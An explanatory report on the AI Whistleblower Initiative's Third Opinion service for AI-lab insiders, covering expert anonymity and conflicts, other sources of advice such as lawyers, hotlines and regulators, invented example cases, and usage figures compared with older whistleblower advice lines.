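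The timing of an expert's writing can still expose an insider. Suppose Ana asks in March when a lab should retest a coding model's safeguards, and in April one of her experts publishes an essay on that question. The director who cancelled Kestrel's retest reads it and wonders who has been talking to the expert. AIWI tells experts not to use a question if a third party could work out that the expert had been in contact with someone through Third Opinion. But the expert doesn't know that Omega has just cancelled a retest, so can't judge the risk. Ana could ask AIWI to have the expert wait until some months after the release before writing about the topic. AIWI doesn't mention offering this, but an expert who cares about insiders would probably agree.

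The permission also benefits insiders. AIWI presents it as a chance to tell independent researchers what practitioners are worried about. If Omega retests its models because of the essay, Ana gets what she wanted without accusing anyone.

AIWI also tells experts never to advise an insider to break a contract. This protects experts from the legal trouble that encouraging a breach can cause, and it protects insiders from being urged to take risks that the expert doesn't share. However, a contract may appear to forbid a report that the law protects, and a machine-learning researcher is unlikely to recognize such a case. The researcher can tell Ana that skipping the retest would be extremely dangerous, but should leave the question of whom she may tell to a lawyer. A lawyer answering AIWI's sample question about non-disparagement clauses could say that a clause is probably void without advising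 the insider to break it, though a cautious lawyer might not say even that.

OAISIS advertised "qualified, unbiased assessments" when it launched the service, but AIWI says it can't guarantee that the answers are correct because "our experts are human". Anonymity makes mistakes harder to correct. An anonymous expert doesn't risk their reputation by being careless, Ana can't look up their track record, and the expert may never find out what happened at the lab.

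### Rules for experts elsewhere

Other organizations that consult outside experts commonly have rules about conflicts of interest. Under the standard contract of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), experts accept a code of conduct and declare that they have no conflicts. Commercial expert networks, which sell companies conversations with specialists, also have rules. OnFrontiers' *Expert Participation Agreement* requires training on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, allows background checks, and lets OnFrontiers show the results to potential clients.

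Third Bridge's *Specialist Terms and Conditions* require specialists to end a consultation and inform the company immediately if they notice a conflict before, during or after it. Specialists who have to stop early get their fee for the time they spent plus another 15 minutes, so they lose less money by being honest.

AIWI describes a confidentiality promise but mentions no declaration of interests. AIWI couldn't copy EMA's declaration exactly, because experts can't declare that they have no conflict with a company nobody has named. It could instead ask them to list every AI company that has employed them, paid them, given them shares or special access to its models, or received a job application from them in the past few years. AIWI would then pass the list to Ana without the expert's name, and she could check it for Omega. In a small field the list might identify the expert, so some would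 agree only to a rougher version, such as "has worked at one of the large labs and owns no shares", though Ana would still learn more from that than from the word "independent".

Third Bridge's rule about conflicts that appear later would also be useful. If later news about Kestrel made an expert realize that Ana's question was probably about the expert's old employer, the expert should tell AIWI, which could warn Ana if she was still logging in.

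### The people behind AIWI

Since Ana can't vet the experts herself, she has to trust the people who choose them. Koch has been interested in AI safety since 2016, when he volunteered as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research center. According to AIWI's *Karl Koch*, he later worked as a management consultant and started a software company, which another firm bought in 2023. Max Nebl runs security and technology. AIWI describes both as former tech entrepreneurs with a background in AI safety and open-source development.

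AIWI lists ten people on its team, three of them volunteers. Their descriptions cover law, communications, operations and technical systems, but none mentions machine learning research. This is a sensible team for protecting insiders and helping them word a question. It is less well equipped to notice when a confident expert is out of date, which is another reason to consult more than one expert.

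Whistleblower-Netzwerk, which hosts AIWI, contributes experience with whistleblowers, and its managing director, Kosmas Zittel, appears on AIWI's team page as a partner. AIWI also recommends Whistleblower-Netzwerk as one of seven support organizations in its Contact Hub, but the entry doesn't mention the hosting. The recommendation is easy to defend because Whistleblower-Netzwerk is the largest such organization in Germany and its help is free, but AIWI should disclose the connection alongside it.

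AIWI's *Support Us* says that AIWI relies solely on donations, including in cryptocurrency, and that European donors can pay into Whistleblower-Netzwerk's bank account. It names no donors, though Labenz has disclosed that he is one. AIWI says it has no association with any AI lab, government or other organization that would give it a conflict of interest. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but outsiders can't check it. Some donors may have good reasons to stay private, especially if they work at a lab. AIWI could still publish how much of its money comes from its largest donor and whether that donor has a stake in an AI company or in restricting one.

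AIWI thanks 14 supporters by name on its home page, including Labenz, the former OpenAI engineer William Saunders and Giovanni Pellerano of GlobaLeaks, the software that Third Opinion uses. AIWI doesn't say there that any of them has answered an insider's question, so an employer who finds one of its contractors on the list can't conclude that the contractor advises whistleblowers through Third Opinion.

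### When AIWI has a position of its own

AIWI also tries to change what companies and governments do. In the summer of 2025 it started the Publish Your Policies campaign, which asks AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and data on how well they work. Koch said that more than 30 organizations had joined, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project and, when he left OpenAI, was prepared to lose his shares rather than give up the right to criticize the company. OpenAI was the only company targeted by the campaign that had already published its policy, and it later revised it. AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances* quotes The Information's finding in January 2026 that OpenAI had partly or fully addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

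AIWI's *Engagement and Advocacy* describes how AIWI advised on the whistleblowing channel that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025 and contributed to the whistleblowing section of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which grades AI companies. The index recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta publish their whistleblowing policies, which AIWI's own campaign also demanded. AIWI's work on whistleblower laws includes the guide by Ganz and Koch.

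AIWI's campaign hardly matters for most questions. It takes no position on whether a lab should retest a coding model after a one-in-five failure, and an expert on malware may never have heard of it. But Third Opinion also accepts questions about whistleblower protections and how companies handle internal criticism. If Ana asked whether it was unusual for Omega to keep its whistleblowing policy secret, AIWI would have to find neutral experts on a subject where it has a public position and many of the people it knows have signed its call. It should tell her this and look for at least one expert who hasn't signed.

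An insider might also worry that AIWI will use their question in its campaigns. AIWI promises not to act on a question without consent, and a well-worded question contains little to use. But Koch has told a podcast audience that a leading company's misuse monitoring was broken for weeks, without saying how he knew. Although the story may have had nothing to do with Third Opinion, a nervous listener at that company could still wonder whether it came from a user's question. AIWI would reassure its users by stating whether it ever mentions questions in public, even in general terms.

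### Who is asking?

The experts also have to trust a stranger. Anyone can write to Third Opinion, and AIWI asks only for a confirmation of good faith and a type of organization, which a liar can easily supply. A journalist, competitor or employer could pretend to be an insider.

A journalist might want a line such as "three independent experts called the practice reckless". That would be misleading if the experts had answered a general question and knew nothing about the company. A rival lab could get free advice on designing its safeguards, which does little harm and might do some good. It would be worse if someone asked which weaknesses in a model's safeguards are easiest to exploit and presented this as a safety concern. AIWI's staff read every question before any expert does, and should reject that one.

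An employer has more to gain from learning who the experts are. Omega could pose as a worried employee and ask for their names to find out which outside researchers advise its staff. An expert who agreed would be identifying themselves to the company that decides whether they can test its next model. AIWI prevents this by withholding names by default, though a distinctive writing style could still identify an expert. The same risk makes it hard to tell a real insider who the expert is. Ana wants a name so that she can rule out a friend of Omega, but the expert wants to withhold it in case Ana is really Omega writing under a false identity. An anonymous list of the expert's ties would give Ana most of what she needs without revealing who the expert is.

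AIWI could demand more proof that Third Opinion's users are insiders, but company trivia questions like those in its survey would reveal where each user works, which the service is designed to avoid, and an employer could easily answer them. The call is a gentler check, because someone who claims to work on model safeguards should be able to discuss them sensibly without naming a company. If an insider prefers to do everything in writing, the staff have less evidence to judge by.

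A light check is probably right because so little is at stake in most answers. AIWI describes what experts promise to keep secret but mentions no similar promise from the people who ask, so experts should write each answer as if a newspaper might print it and the strictest lab in the industry might read it. They can still be frank about what a lab ought to do if they state their assumptions and make clear that they are judging a general practice, not a particular company.

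## Where else can an unsure insider get advice?

Third Opinion's experts can judge a general practice but not what a particular company did. If Ana needs advice on what happened with Kestrel, she has to ask someone who can hear the facts, usually a lawyer or someone inside Omega. Some of these people can act on what she tells them even if she doesn't want them to.

Her main options in the United States compare roughly like this:

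| | Expert through Third Opinion | Specialist lawyer | Company channel | Regulator | Trusted colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential facts allowed? | No | Usually | Yes | Usually, to report a suspected violation | Only if the colleague is cleared to know them |
| Privilege? | No | Yes | If any, it belongs to the company | No | No |
| Anonymity? | Yes | Often, for the first talk | On some hotlines | Sometimes | No |
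| Technical knowledge | High, but the expert sees only a general question | Usually low | High, with access to the facts | Varies | High, perhaps with access to the facts |
| Cost | Free | First talk often free | Free | Free | Free |
| What the adviser may do with the information | Let it inform research | Very little without the client's consent | Review it, escalate it or investigate | Investigate the company | Keep quiet, or tell a manager |

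No adviser in the table is good at everything, so Ana may well need two. The people who could tell her whether a filter would catch Kestrel's malware work at Omega, and a lawyer who will keep her concern confidential probably can't say whether one attempt in five is alarming.

### Calling an expert directly

Some experts talk to insiders directly. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies do about safety, offered confidential calls about the companies' safety practices, policies and commitments. The offer was open to current and prospective employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Meta AI. A call would suit a benchmarking question well, because the caller could get an answer in minutes and ask a follow-up at once. However, the researcher would hear the caller's voice and could have to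 testify about the call. The service was an experiment, so a caller should check that it still exists.

It's easy to say too much in a direct conversation. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organization, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relied on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures but didn't identify the information or the organization, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers were seeking advice, reporting a danger or doing something else. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings expose the risks of letting the industry regulate itself. An employee who wants an outside opinion should assume that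 OpenAI will dismiss even well-meaning employees for sharing confidential facts with safety researchers.

### Free first talks with lawyers

Three organizations offer AI insiders free legal advice before they disclose anything.

**Psst.org** has the most detailed offer for people who are unsure. It invites anyone with non-public information or concerns in the public interest to write to its encrypted online "Safe", though it currently gives priority to people in tech and US government bodies. Psst says these people may have only a small piece of the story and may not know whether their concern is valid. They can ask for a "gut check" from its lawyers, who aim to arrange a meeting within five days and take more urgent requests over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The first consultation is free and can be anonymous, but the insider must leave a way to reply, such as a new encrypted email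 address that doesn't contain their name.

An insider can also store a concern in the Safe and ask the lawyers to get in touch only if somebody else deposits something similar. The lawyers find matches by company and area of work, which the Safe leaves unencrypted for them, and they talk to each depositor separately. Ana would learn from a match that she wasn't the only person worried, though two people can misunderstand the same event in the same way. If no match appeared, she could conclude almost nothing, since most of her colleagues have probably never heard of the Safe.

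Psst describes stored information as "protected under legal privilege". That is probably true if the depositor is asking for legal advice, but less certain if they only want to store a note safely, because privilege depends on seeking legal help. An unsure insider is therefore better off ticking the box for a consultation. TIME adds that the Safe is slightly easier to attack than an app like Signal because it runs in a browser, and that privilege protects only against people who respect the law.

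**The Signals Network** helps people in the United States and internationally who have publicly disclosed a threat to the public interest through their work, or are thinking of doing so. Its *How we support whistleblowers* describes the services as free but not guaranteed. The organization received 151 requests and supported 40 whistleblowers in 2024, according to its executive director (Halgand-Mishra, 2025). The first contact can be anonymous, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network*. The organization doesn't represent anyone until both sides have signed an agreement. It says privilege covers clients who are seeking legal advice, and it treats everything else as confidential but not privileged. Privilege can also cover people who are trying to become clients, so Ana should say in her first message that she wants legal advice, and save the facts until she knows she is talking to a lawyer.

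The Signals Network's *Contact Us* also warns people not to write their request with an AI tool, because this may jeopardize privilege. Few people should need such a tool, since a request for a lawyer can be very short.

**LASST** (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) is the most specialized of the three. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded it in 2024. It is open to current and former employees, contractors and other AI insiders, as well as supporters such as relatives and journalists, but only for legal issues in the United States. AIWI's *LASST* describes the advice as free, privileged and available at any stage. AIWI said in November 2025 that the first conversation could be anonymous. LASST's fund can pay for technical consultants when their work relates to the legal services, which fits the *Kovel* rule.

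It is unclear whether the fund still operates. AIWI still presented it as open in July 2026, but Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, had marked it "inactive" in April. *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, the organization's fundraising page, describes advocacy, court briefs and research but doesn't mention help for whistleblowers. The directory may be wrong, but an insider with a deadline should also contact Psst if LASST doesn't answer within a day or two.

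LASST asks for a very general first message, with nothing that might break a confidentiality agreement. Psst asks for details of the concern but no documents, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*. Psst probably asks for more detail because only its lawyers can decrypt what people put in the Safe. Ana could send Psst a short description without the test result, then ask the lawyer on the call whether her NDA allows her to share the result.

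On one page, AIWI describes Psst's support as global, but its Contact Hub lists only the United States and Britain. AIWI says Psst's lawyers are licensed in California, New York and Washington DC. An employee in Berlin can probably have a useful first talk with Psst but will need a German lawyer for advice on German law. A national advice organization may be able to find one faster.

### What a company hotline can answer

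OpenAI (2026) encourages unsure employees to use its internal channels. Its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 says staff who don't know whether something counts as misconduct should "tell us anyway". They can write or speak anonymously to its Integrity Line, which has run 24 hours a day since April 2024. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify them, and its compliance team can reply without learning who they are.

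The hotline's great advantage is that the people who run it can find out what happened, which an outside expert can't. If Omega had a similar line, the people running it could ask the director why he cancelled the retest, and they might learn that another team had already fixed the weakness.

OpenAI treats a safety concern differently from misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises to give notice once its review is over but sets no deadline, and it doesn't consider the review a formal investigation. The compliance team consults internal specialists to determine whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It can then pass the concern to senior leaders, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

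Asking the compliance team is a sensible way to uncover a decision that nobody senior knew about, but much less useful to someone who thinks the senior people are wrong. If Ana asked whether skipping the retest was reckless, the team could truthfully answer that the appropriate people had considered it. She would learn who had decided, but not whether an independent expert would agree with them.

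She also couldn't take the question back. The compliance team tracks each concern and may open a case even if she only meant to ask. Leaving out her name wouldn't help much either, because the hotline's staff work for the company that could identify her.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objects that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company against a complaint. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, the compliance team manages the hotline, which may reduce this conflict of interest. But the compliance team also works for OpenAI, as does any lawyer it brings in. If that lawyer interviews an employee, the attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, which can later choose to reveal the conversation.

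OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, so an employee doesn't have to be certain. However, AIWI warns that company policies generally don't give employees enforceable rights. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers bring over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people who report concerns do so internally first, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. Comparing the risks would require knowing what share of each group suffered retaliation.

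Anthropic has separate channels for different subjects. Its *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out its safety commitments. AIWI says that the anonymous channel uses software from NAVEX, an outside company, and seems to be open to research partners and evaluation organizations as well as employees. The published policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, and Anthropic says that other policies, which it hasn't published, cover other misconduct.

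The general forum is the natural place for an Anthropic employee to ask an ordinary question, such as why a test changed. But Anthropic mentions anonymity only for the RSP channel, so someone who wants to ask anonymously about a practice that the RSP doesn't cover may have no way to do so inside the company. Employees can presumably check the unpublished policies to see whether this is the case.

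### Regulators mostly want reports

The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool appears only to receive reports. Transformer describes it as a way to report concerns securely and mentions no advice. An insider can reasonably ask EU authorities whether a report can be anonymous or what happens after it arrives, since they must have staff who explain the reporting procedures. But those staff don't have to say whether a failed safety test is serious enough to report.

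California's attorney general runs a hotline that, according to OpenAI, takes information about possible violations of laws, including SB 53, and about potentially catastrophic safety issues. It is also for people who have something to report. A caller with a hypothetical question might get a helpful answer, but shouldn't expect a technical judgment or legal advice, because the attorney general's lawyers work for the state.

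A regulator also doesn't need the caller's permission to investigate, so if Ana mentions Kestrel and the official thinks Omega has broken the law, she can't stop an investigation. AIWI points out that an insider's own lawyer can protect their anonymity in ways that agency staff can't guarantee. It makes sense to have the lawyer call and ask about the procedure, so the official never learns who the client is.

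### Asking colleagues

Most insiders probably ask a colleague before they think of any of these services. Sometimes this is the best choice, because a colleague on the same project already knows the facts and can say at once, for example, that a missing test was rerun on Tuesday. Asking why a test changed is also a normal part of the job, and it doesn't look like an accusation if the insider asks early and casually.

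In September 2026, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, set off many such conversations. The Irish Times, in an article from The New York Times, reported that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were discussing AI's risks in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Two people said some workers joked that they had lost count of the private safety chats they were in. Around the same time, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments.

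These groups can make a worried employee feel less alone, and can put pressure on executives that one person can't. They are not as good at telling whether a particular worry is justified. People join a safety chat because they are already concerned, so ten members agreeing that skipping a retest sounds reckless is much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. One Anthropic employee responded to Coxon's statement with "It's what we've all been saying." Ana would learn more from a calm colleague who had worked on retests and had no strong views about the industry.

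Chats that include people from several companies are riskier. If Ana mentions Kestrel's weakness in one, she may be giving a trade secret to a competitor. She could ask the others only whether their labs would retest, but an honest answer might reveal their employers' secrets. Encryption protects the messages in transit, but a member of the group can still take a screenshot.

A company may object to the chat itself. OpenAI's 2026 policy lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct involving business records, and the unauthorized use of alternative channels as a security violation. American labor law protects many employees who discuss their working conditions with each other, but it less clearly protects discussions about whether a product is dangerous.

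A trusted friend may also tell others, as Labenz's fellow tester did. The tester may have meant no harm, or may have felt obliged to tell the company. Before confiding in a colleague, Ana should consider what they would do if a manager asked them directly.

Two colleagues who share a worry may want to see a lawyer together. The Tech Worker Handbook warns that attorney-client privilege doesn't apply if someone is present whom the lawyer isn't representing in the same matter. They should therefore tell the lawyer in advance that they both want to come, so the lawyer can decide whether to represent both or speak to each alone.

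### Three invented cases

Maya has a doubt about a safety test her team runs, which measures whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. A new model scored slightly above the limit for release, so the team raised the limit. When Maya asked why, her manager called it normal recalibration. The release is three months away.

Maya should try Third Opinion first. She has the company's explanation but no independent standard to judge it by. She can ask when a lab may reasonably change a test's limit after seeing the result, and what evidence it should record. An expert might answer that the change is fine if the lab has found a fault in the test and rescores its older models. Maya can check both without telling anyone outside the company. A lawyer couldn't tell her what normal recalibration looks like, and friends in a safety chat would probably be suspicious before they had heard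 the details. If the release were on Friday, she should go to senior safety staff or the company hotline instead, because the experts' answer would come too late and only people inside could delay the release.

Jonas is leaving an AI company, which has given him seven days to sign an agreement. If he doesn't promise never to criticize the company, he may lose shares he has already earned.

Jonas needs a lawyer that day, because his question is legal, somebody has to read the exact wording, and his deadline would pass long before Third Opinion could find an expert. He should ask the company for more time and contact Psst over Signal, because a meeting in five days would leave him only two days before the deadline. Psst doesn't focus on individual labor disputes but refers people to specialized lawyers, so he should meanwhile look for an employment lawyer himself. The lawyer should check whether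 the clause could stop him from talking to the SEC, since AIWI notes that agreements that do this may violate the SEC's rules.

A lot of money can depend on this advice. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Jonas can't count on similar coverage.

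Ruth arranges outside testing for a developer in California. She sees a letter in which the company told a regulator that independent testers had examined its latest model before release. As far as she knows, nobody outside the company had access to the model.

Ruth should also start with a lawyer. She knows without asking an AI expert that companies shouldn't mislead regulators, but she needs to find out whether this statement could be illegal, whom to tell, and what she may do with the letter. Because she suspects a violation of law, federal trade-secret immunity should let her tell a lawyer about it in confidence. She shouldn't copy the letter to her own computer before that conversation, since the company might accuse her of theft.

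Another department could have hired testers without telling Ruth, so there may be an innocent explanation. Asking the company hotline could settle this quickly, but it might warn whoever wrote the letter. A lawyer can help her decide whether to ask inside the company first or go straight to the regulator. AIWI notes that California's Labor Code protects workers who report a violation of any law either internally or to a regulator, so once Ruth has chosen, reporting may protect her better than continuing to ask colleagues what they think.

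## How much are these services used?

AIWI doesn't appear to have published how many questions Third Opinion has received, answered, turned away or passed on to lawyers. *Launching Third Opinion*, written when the service was a week old, contains no figures. AIWI's home page had none in July 2026 either, and its list of publications from that month included no report on use.

AIWI does publish other numbers. For example, it has collected 22 cases of people who spoke up publicly or through the press. It found the 16 anonymous cases in journalists' reports from March 2025 to February 2026. Six were about OpenAI and five about xAI. AIWI doesn't say in its newsletter whether any of these people had asked for an expert's opinion first.

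### How many people might need advice

On The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025, Labenz asked Koch how many people would ever face a decision like his own over GPT-4. Koch called the question "super difficult". He estimated that a few thousand people worldwide could see the most serious problems, such as a company failing to control its model, and guessed that the really critical cases might number "in the dozens". That was the total number of critical cases he expected before AI transforms the world, and he said it depended on how long that takes. Labenz had arrived at about the same numbers.

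Koch also described a much larger group, including outside evaluators, suppliers and workers who label training data, who might see one bad practice without knowing the full situation. Third Opinion accepts questions about much more than loss of control, so it could reasonably expect more questions than there are critical cases.

Labenz pointed out that if everything went well, nobody would call AIWI. Koch replied that he wasn't aiming for a thousand whistleblowers, or for none, and just wanted to be ready. Low use could therefore be a good or a bad sign.

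Insiders may not know that Third Opinion exists. Few respondents to AIWI's first survey could name any support organization. Others may know about it but not trust it. In one of the anonymous cases that AIWI collected, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a custom version of ChatGPT to compare leaked news stories with internal Slack messages and email. An employee who has read about that may decide not to put anything in writing, even over Tor. Other insiders may get good answers from their own company or from friends. It is also possible that few insiders have serious worries.

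A single total can't distinguish between these explanations, but other evidence could. If the main reason is that insiders haven't heard of the service, questions should increase after publicity. A survey could ask insiders who know about the service why they haven't used it. Companies with good internal channels could publish how many safety concerns they received and how quickly they answered them. Low need would be the hardest explanation to confirm, because outsiders can't tell whether insiders had no concerns or were afraid to ask.

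### What older advice lines report

Protect, a British charity, gives free and confidential legal advice to workers with concerns about wrongdoing. Anyone can phone or fill in a web form, and callers range from gig workers to chief executives. According to Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026), the charity took on 3,589 new cases in 2025, 8 percent more than in 2024, and handled 19,645 calls and emails. That is more than five contacts per case, so counting contacts instead of cases can make a service look five times as busy.

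Many of these people contacted Protect too late for a service like Third Opinion to help. One of them, whom Protect calls Georgia, worked in luxury retail and reported her manager for overcharging a customer and keeping the difference. Her employer made her repeat the accusation in front of the manager, then dismissed her the next day. She contacted Protect as the deadline for a tribunal claim approached.

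Figures for charities give some idea of how many people seek advice before they report. According to Civil Society's *Whistleblowing line sees 37% increase in calls from charitable sector* (2026), 549 people from the sector called Protect in 2025, and 375 of them had already raised their concern at the charity. The other 174, or 32 percent, may have called before raising theirs. The share was 34 percent in 2024. Some of the 174 may have already raised their concern without telling Protect. The callers also included volunteers and trustees, so the share could be quite different at a technology company.

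The Huis voor Klokkenluiders, the Dutch public authority for whistleblowers, advises people who suspect wrongdoing that they came across through their work. It also answers general questions from employers, lawyers and the confidential advisers that many Dutch workplaces have. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), people contacted it 3,262 times in 2025. It received 697 new requests for advice, about 50 percent more than in 2024, and newly classed 41 cases as suspected wrongdoing under the whistleblower law.

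Those three numbers describe the same year's work. The law didn't apply to 28 percent of the contacts because there was no working relationship, as when a patient complains about a hospital. The authority also says it can help many people at the first contact, before their problem becomes a case. If AIWI reports an increase in contacts, readers will need to know which kind of number it means.

The authority reports that 88 percent of the people who asked for advice had been disadvantaged after making a report, for example by being dismissed or threatened with dismissal. If the figure covers everyone who asked for advice, at most about 12 percent asked before reporting anything. Some of the others may not have realized that they had made a report. Huis voor Klokkenluiders describes employees who tell a manager about a problem without calling it a report, and whose employer is already treating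 them badly by the time they look for advice.

Transparency International Ireland, an anti-corruption organization, runs a Speak Up Helpline for whistleblowers, witnesses and victims of wrongdoing. The helpline received 1,432 unique calls from 2020 to 2024, about 286 a year, according to the organization's *Speak Up Report 2025* (2025). The organization classed 565 of the callers (39.5 percent) as whistleblowers. It is unclear how many of them sought advice before reporting, because the organization describes this group in one place as people who had reported wrongdoing at work, and in another as people who wanted advice on making a report or dealing with the consequences.

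The Irish figures also show two reasons why use can change when the amount of wrongdoing doesn't. The number of callers classed as whistleblowers rose by 43 percent in the year after a stronger whistleblower law took effect in January 2023. Employers probably didn't behave that much worse, so presumably more workers had heard that they had rights. The other reason is that services can only help a limited number of people. Transparency International Ireland has a waiting list for its free legal advice, and in 2024 its law center offered 45 appointments and took on 23 clients. Third Opinion may also be unable to handle many questions at once, because it has to find new experts for each one.

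### Applying a national rate to AI insiders

Protect's 3,589 cases come to roughly 1.1 for every 10,000 of the United Kingdom's 34 million or so workers. As a rough estimate, if 3,000 AI insiders asked for advice at the same rate, there would be about one case every three years. If only a third of those who sought advice did so before reporting, Third Opinion would get about one question a decade.

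At Protect's full rate, Third Opinion would receive nothing in almost three years out of four, so receiving nothing in a given year would be weak evidence that AIWI was doing something wrong.

The number of insiders who could use advice is almost certainly higher than this. Unlike most British workers, they build products that their own employers describe as potentially catastrophic, and they have fewer established rules to check a doubt against than many of those workers do. It is also much easier to tell 3,000 people about a service than 34 million. AIWI's collection includes 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists in one year. They came from a larger group than Koch's few thousand, since some of the people worked for big technology companies or as data annotators, but that group must still have had many more than 0.3 worries that year.

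The estimate is therefore a rough minimum for how many insiders have something to ask. The number who write to Third Opinion could be lower, because even worried insiders won't write if they distrust the service or have never heard of it.

### The engineers' hotline

Engineers had their own advice line for a year in the 1990s. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest technical society, had supported engineers in ethical disputes before. In the early 1970s, three engineers working on BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, lost their jobs after taking safety concerns to its board. Later investigations confirmed their concerns. Members pressed IEEE to support the three and set up permanent help for others in the same position, and IEEE then filed a brief supporting their lawsuit.

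Stephen Unger, a Columbia University computer scientist who chaired IEEE's ethics committee and answered many of the calls, described IEEE's ethics hotline in *The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support* (1999). It opened in August 1996. Engineers with ethical problems at work called or, more often, emailed, and an experienced committee member usually replied within a few days. The volunteers gave no legal advice, never told anyone what to do and didn't speak for IEEE. They resembled Third Opinion's experts in some ways, except that callers told them what had happened.

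Some of the stories were alarming. One engineer had found that a misplaced valve in his company's respirator could expose infants to dangerously high lung pressure. Another worked on software for monitoring intensive care patients at a hospital, where his group was so far behind schedule that it planned to cut back on testing. Ana's worry about Omega's cancelled retest is similar. The volunteers told some callers who seemed to have been badly treated that their case would be very hard to make, and that they would probably be better off looking for another job.

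The IEEE hotline received one or two calls a week, including routine questions and complaints about stolen credit for research papers. Unger (1999), in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases*, wrote that IEEE had over 330,000 members and had the impression that only a small percentage of them knew about the hotline. He suspected that only a small fraction of existing cases reached it.

IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline in August 1997. By Unger's account, the lawyers and the insurance committee feared that it would lead to lawsuits, although none of the calls had caused any trouble. Unger asked other organizations about their experience. When he described IEEE's fears to the lawyer for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the lawyer asked whether IEEE had cited any cases. The AICPA told Unger that it answered over 7,000 calls a year on its own ethics hotline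 and that nobody had sued over them.

An IEEE task force reviewing the ethics committee's work then recommended reopening the hotline. The task force had prompted the insurance committee to get quotes, which showed that $1 million of cover would cost about $5,000 a year. In February 1998 the treasurer told the executive committee that the available policies weren't satisfactory, but didn't explain why. The executive committee effectively rejected the recommendation.

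Unger was a party to this dispute, and Argintar (1999) objected to his view in *Unger has incorrect perception of IEEE*, a letter to the magazine that had published the article. IEEE's reasons are hard to check because it had not published them by 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, which Unger and other former volunteers helped to write. The volunteers also mention a possible motive besides lawsuits. In 1998 Wally Read, a former IEEE president, said the society shouldn't get involved in ethical disputes between employers and employees, and in 2005 IEEE adopted that position as a formal restriction.

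Read's view is less of a threat to AIWI, which exists to help employees, but the fear of lawsuits could still matter. One AI company has already sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter just for asking about whistleblowing policies. An independent researcher without insurance might stop answering questions after receiving a similar letter, even if a court would never have ruled against them.

### Why accountants called so much more often

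The AICPA had about as many members as IEEE but received roughly 70 to 130 times as many calls, which suggests that use doesn't depend mainly on the size of the profession. The table applies each service's rate of use to 3,000 AI insiders, taking the Dutch workforce as about 10 million.

| Service | Yearly use | Use per 10,000 people | Expected from 3,000 AI insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huis voor Klokkenluiders | 697 requests for advice | 0.7 | 0.2 a year |
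| Protect | 3,589 cases | 1.1 | 0.3 a year |
| IEEE hotline | About 50 to 100 calls | 1.6 to 3.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 a year |
| AICPA hotline | Over 7,000 calls | About 210 | About 64 a year |

Accountants had detailed rules to ask about, and their hotline had been running for years, so calling it was probably an ordinary part of the job. The difference in calls surely doesn't mean that accountants were a hundred times as troubled by their work as engineers. Many of the 7,000 calls may have been about small points that nobody would call whistleblowing. These calls can still be useful, because someone who asks about a small point already knows whom to call about a large one.

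AI insiders are currently more like the engineers, in that they have few settled rules and most have probably never heard of the service. If labs adopted detailed safety standards and insiders got used to asking someone outside the lab about them, a few thousand people could easily ask dozens of questions a year. Most would presumably be minor, so the increase wouldn't mean the labs had become more dangerous.

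### Publishing totals without exposing anyone

AIWI deletes its conversations, but it could still count its cases. When staff close a case, they could add it to running totals, such as the number of questions received, answered by an expert, turned away or passed to a lawyer. The totals wouldn't include dates, employers or topics, so a court that obtained them would learn nothing about any single user. Staff should count each case once, however many messages it takes, and leave out spam.

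Exact totals could still cause trouble if AIWI published them too often. Suppose it reported every three months, and the running total rose from 11 to 12 in the quarter when Omega's director cancelled Kestrel's retest. The director would learn that exactly one person had written to Third Opinion in that period. The person could have worked at any lab, but a manager who already suspected Ana might take the number as confirmation. AIWI could avoid this by publishing once a year, several months late, and using bands instead of exact numbers:

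| | Actual number (invented) | What AIWI would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions received | 24 | 10 to 29 |
| Answered by an expert | 17 | 10 to 29 |
| Turned away or withdrawn | 7 | Fewer than 10 |
| Passed on to a lawyer | 3 | Fewer than 10 |

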